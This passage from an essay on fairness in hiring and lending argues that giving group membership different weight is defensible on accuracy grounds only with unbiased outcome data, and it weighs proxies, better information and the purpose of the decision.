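The accuracy argument applies only if the attribute predicts outcomes differently in the two groups. To show this, an employer or lender would need performance or repayment records for both groups, with enough people near the cutoff and an outcome measure that is not itself biased. Without such records, they can't defend different weights on grounds of accuracy. So far, this is true of the language models in the hiring audits, because Wang and colleagues gave every group qualifications from the same distributions, and the Malt audit had no data on how well freelancers performed.

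If the difference in prediction is real, the next question is whether something other than group explains it. Credit scores may be less reliable in group B because more of its members have only one or two past loans. A lender could then give the score less weight for anyone with so few loans. This would recover much of the accuracy while applying the same rule to every applicant, but the lender would have to check that the number of loans predicts repayment and isn't just a stand-in for race.

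Better information can sometimes remove the conflict. A work sample or a record of rent payments might measure group B as reliably as the existing signal measures group A, so the evaluator could use the same weights for both groups without losing accuracy. An evaluator that could get this information cheaply has a weak excuse for using group membership instead.

Where no such variable or information exists, the choice depends on what the decision is for. When a doctor estimates a patient's risk of disease, a more accurate estimate benefits the patient, and nobody else loses a place because of it. Job applicants compete with one another, and the employer gets most of the benefit from accuracy, while an applicant can be rejected because of a group average that may not describe her. The argument for a single standard is therefore stronger in hiring than in medicine. Lending falls between the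 two, because a loan that the borrower cannot repay harms the borrower as well as the lender.
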